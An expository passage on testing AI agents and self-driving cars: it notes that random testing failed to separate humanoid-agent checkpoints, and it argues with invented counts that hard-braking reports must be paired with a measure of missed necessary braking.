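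Random testing may be unable to tell good versions of an agent apart. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of them had never failed, so there was no basis for choosing between those 36. The weighted test quickly exposed the weak ones and led to a version at least three times as reliable as the one selected by random testing.

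### Counting missed braking too

A developer can lower any count of hard braking by making the policy brake less. Under California's rule, a company could limit its vehicles' braking to 4.9 m/s² and never report another braking event. The invented cut-in would still end without contact. But if the adversary made an emergency stop at 8 m/s², the test vehicle would hit it 2.3 s later at a closing speed of about 10 m/s, even if the test vehicle had started braking immediately. The event would be recorded only as a collision and would not appear in the braking report.

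Each version therefore needs a second figure, the share of urgent but avoidable encounters in which it braked too little or too late. The following counts are invented.

| Version | Needless hard braking per 1,000 mild encounters | Missed necessary braking per 1,000 urgent encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 5 |
| Repair A | 10 | 5 |
| Repair B | 5 | 40 |

Repair B makes the fewest needless stops, but whether it is safer than A depends on how common mild and urgent encounters are and how much harm each error does. If 100 million natural encounters include 100,000 mild ones and 1,000 urgent ones, B makes 500 fewer needless stops than A but fails to brake when needed 35 more times. If every such failure ends in a crash, B causes fewer crashes than A only if more than 7% of the needless stops it avoids would have caused one.
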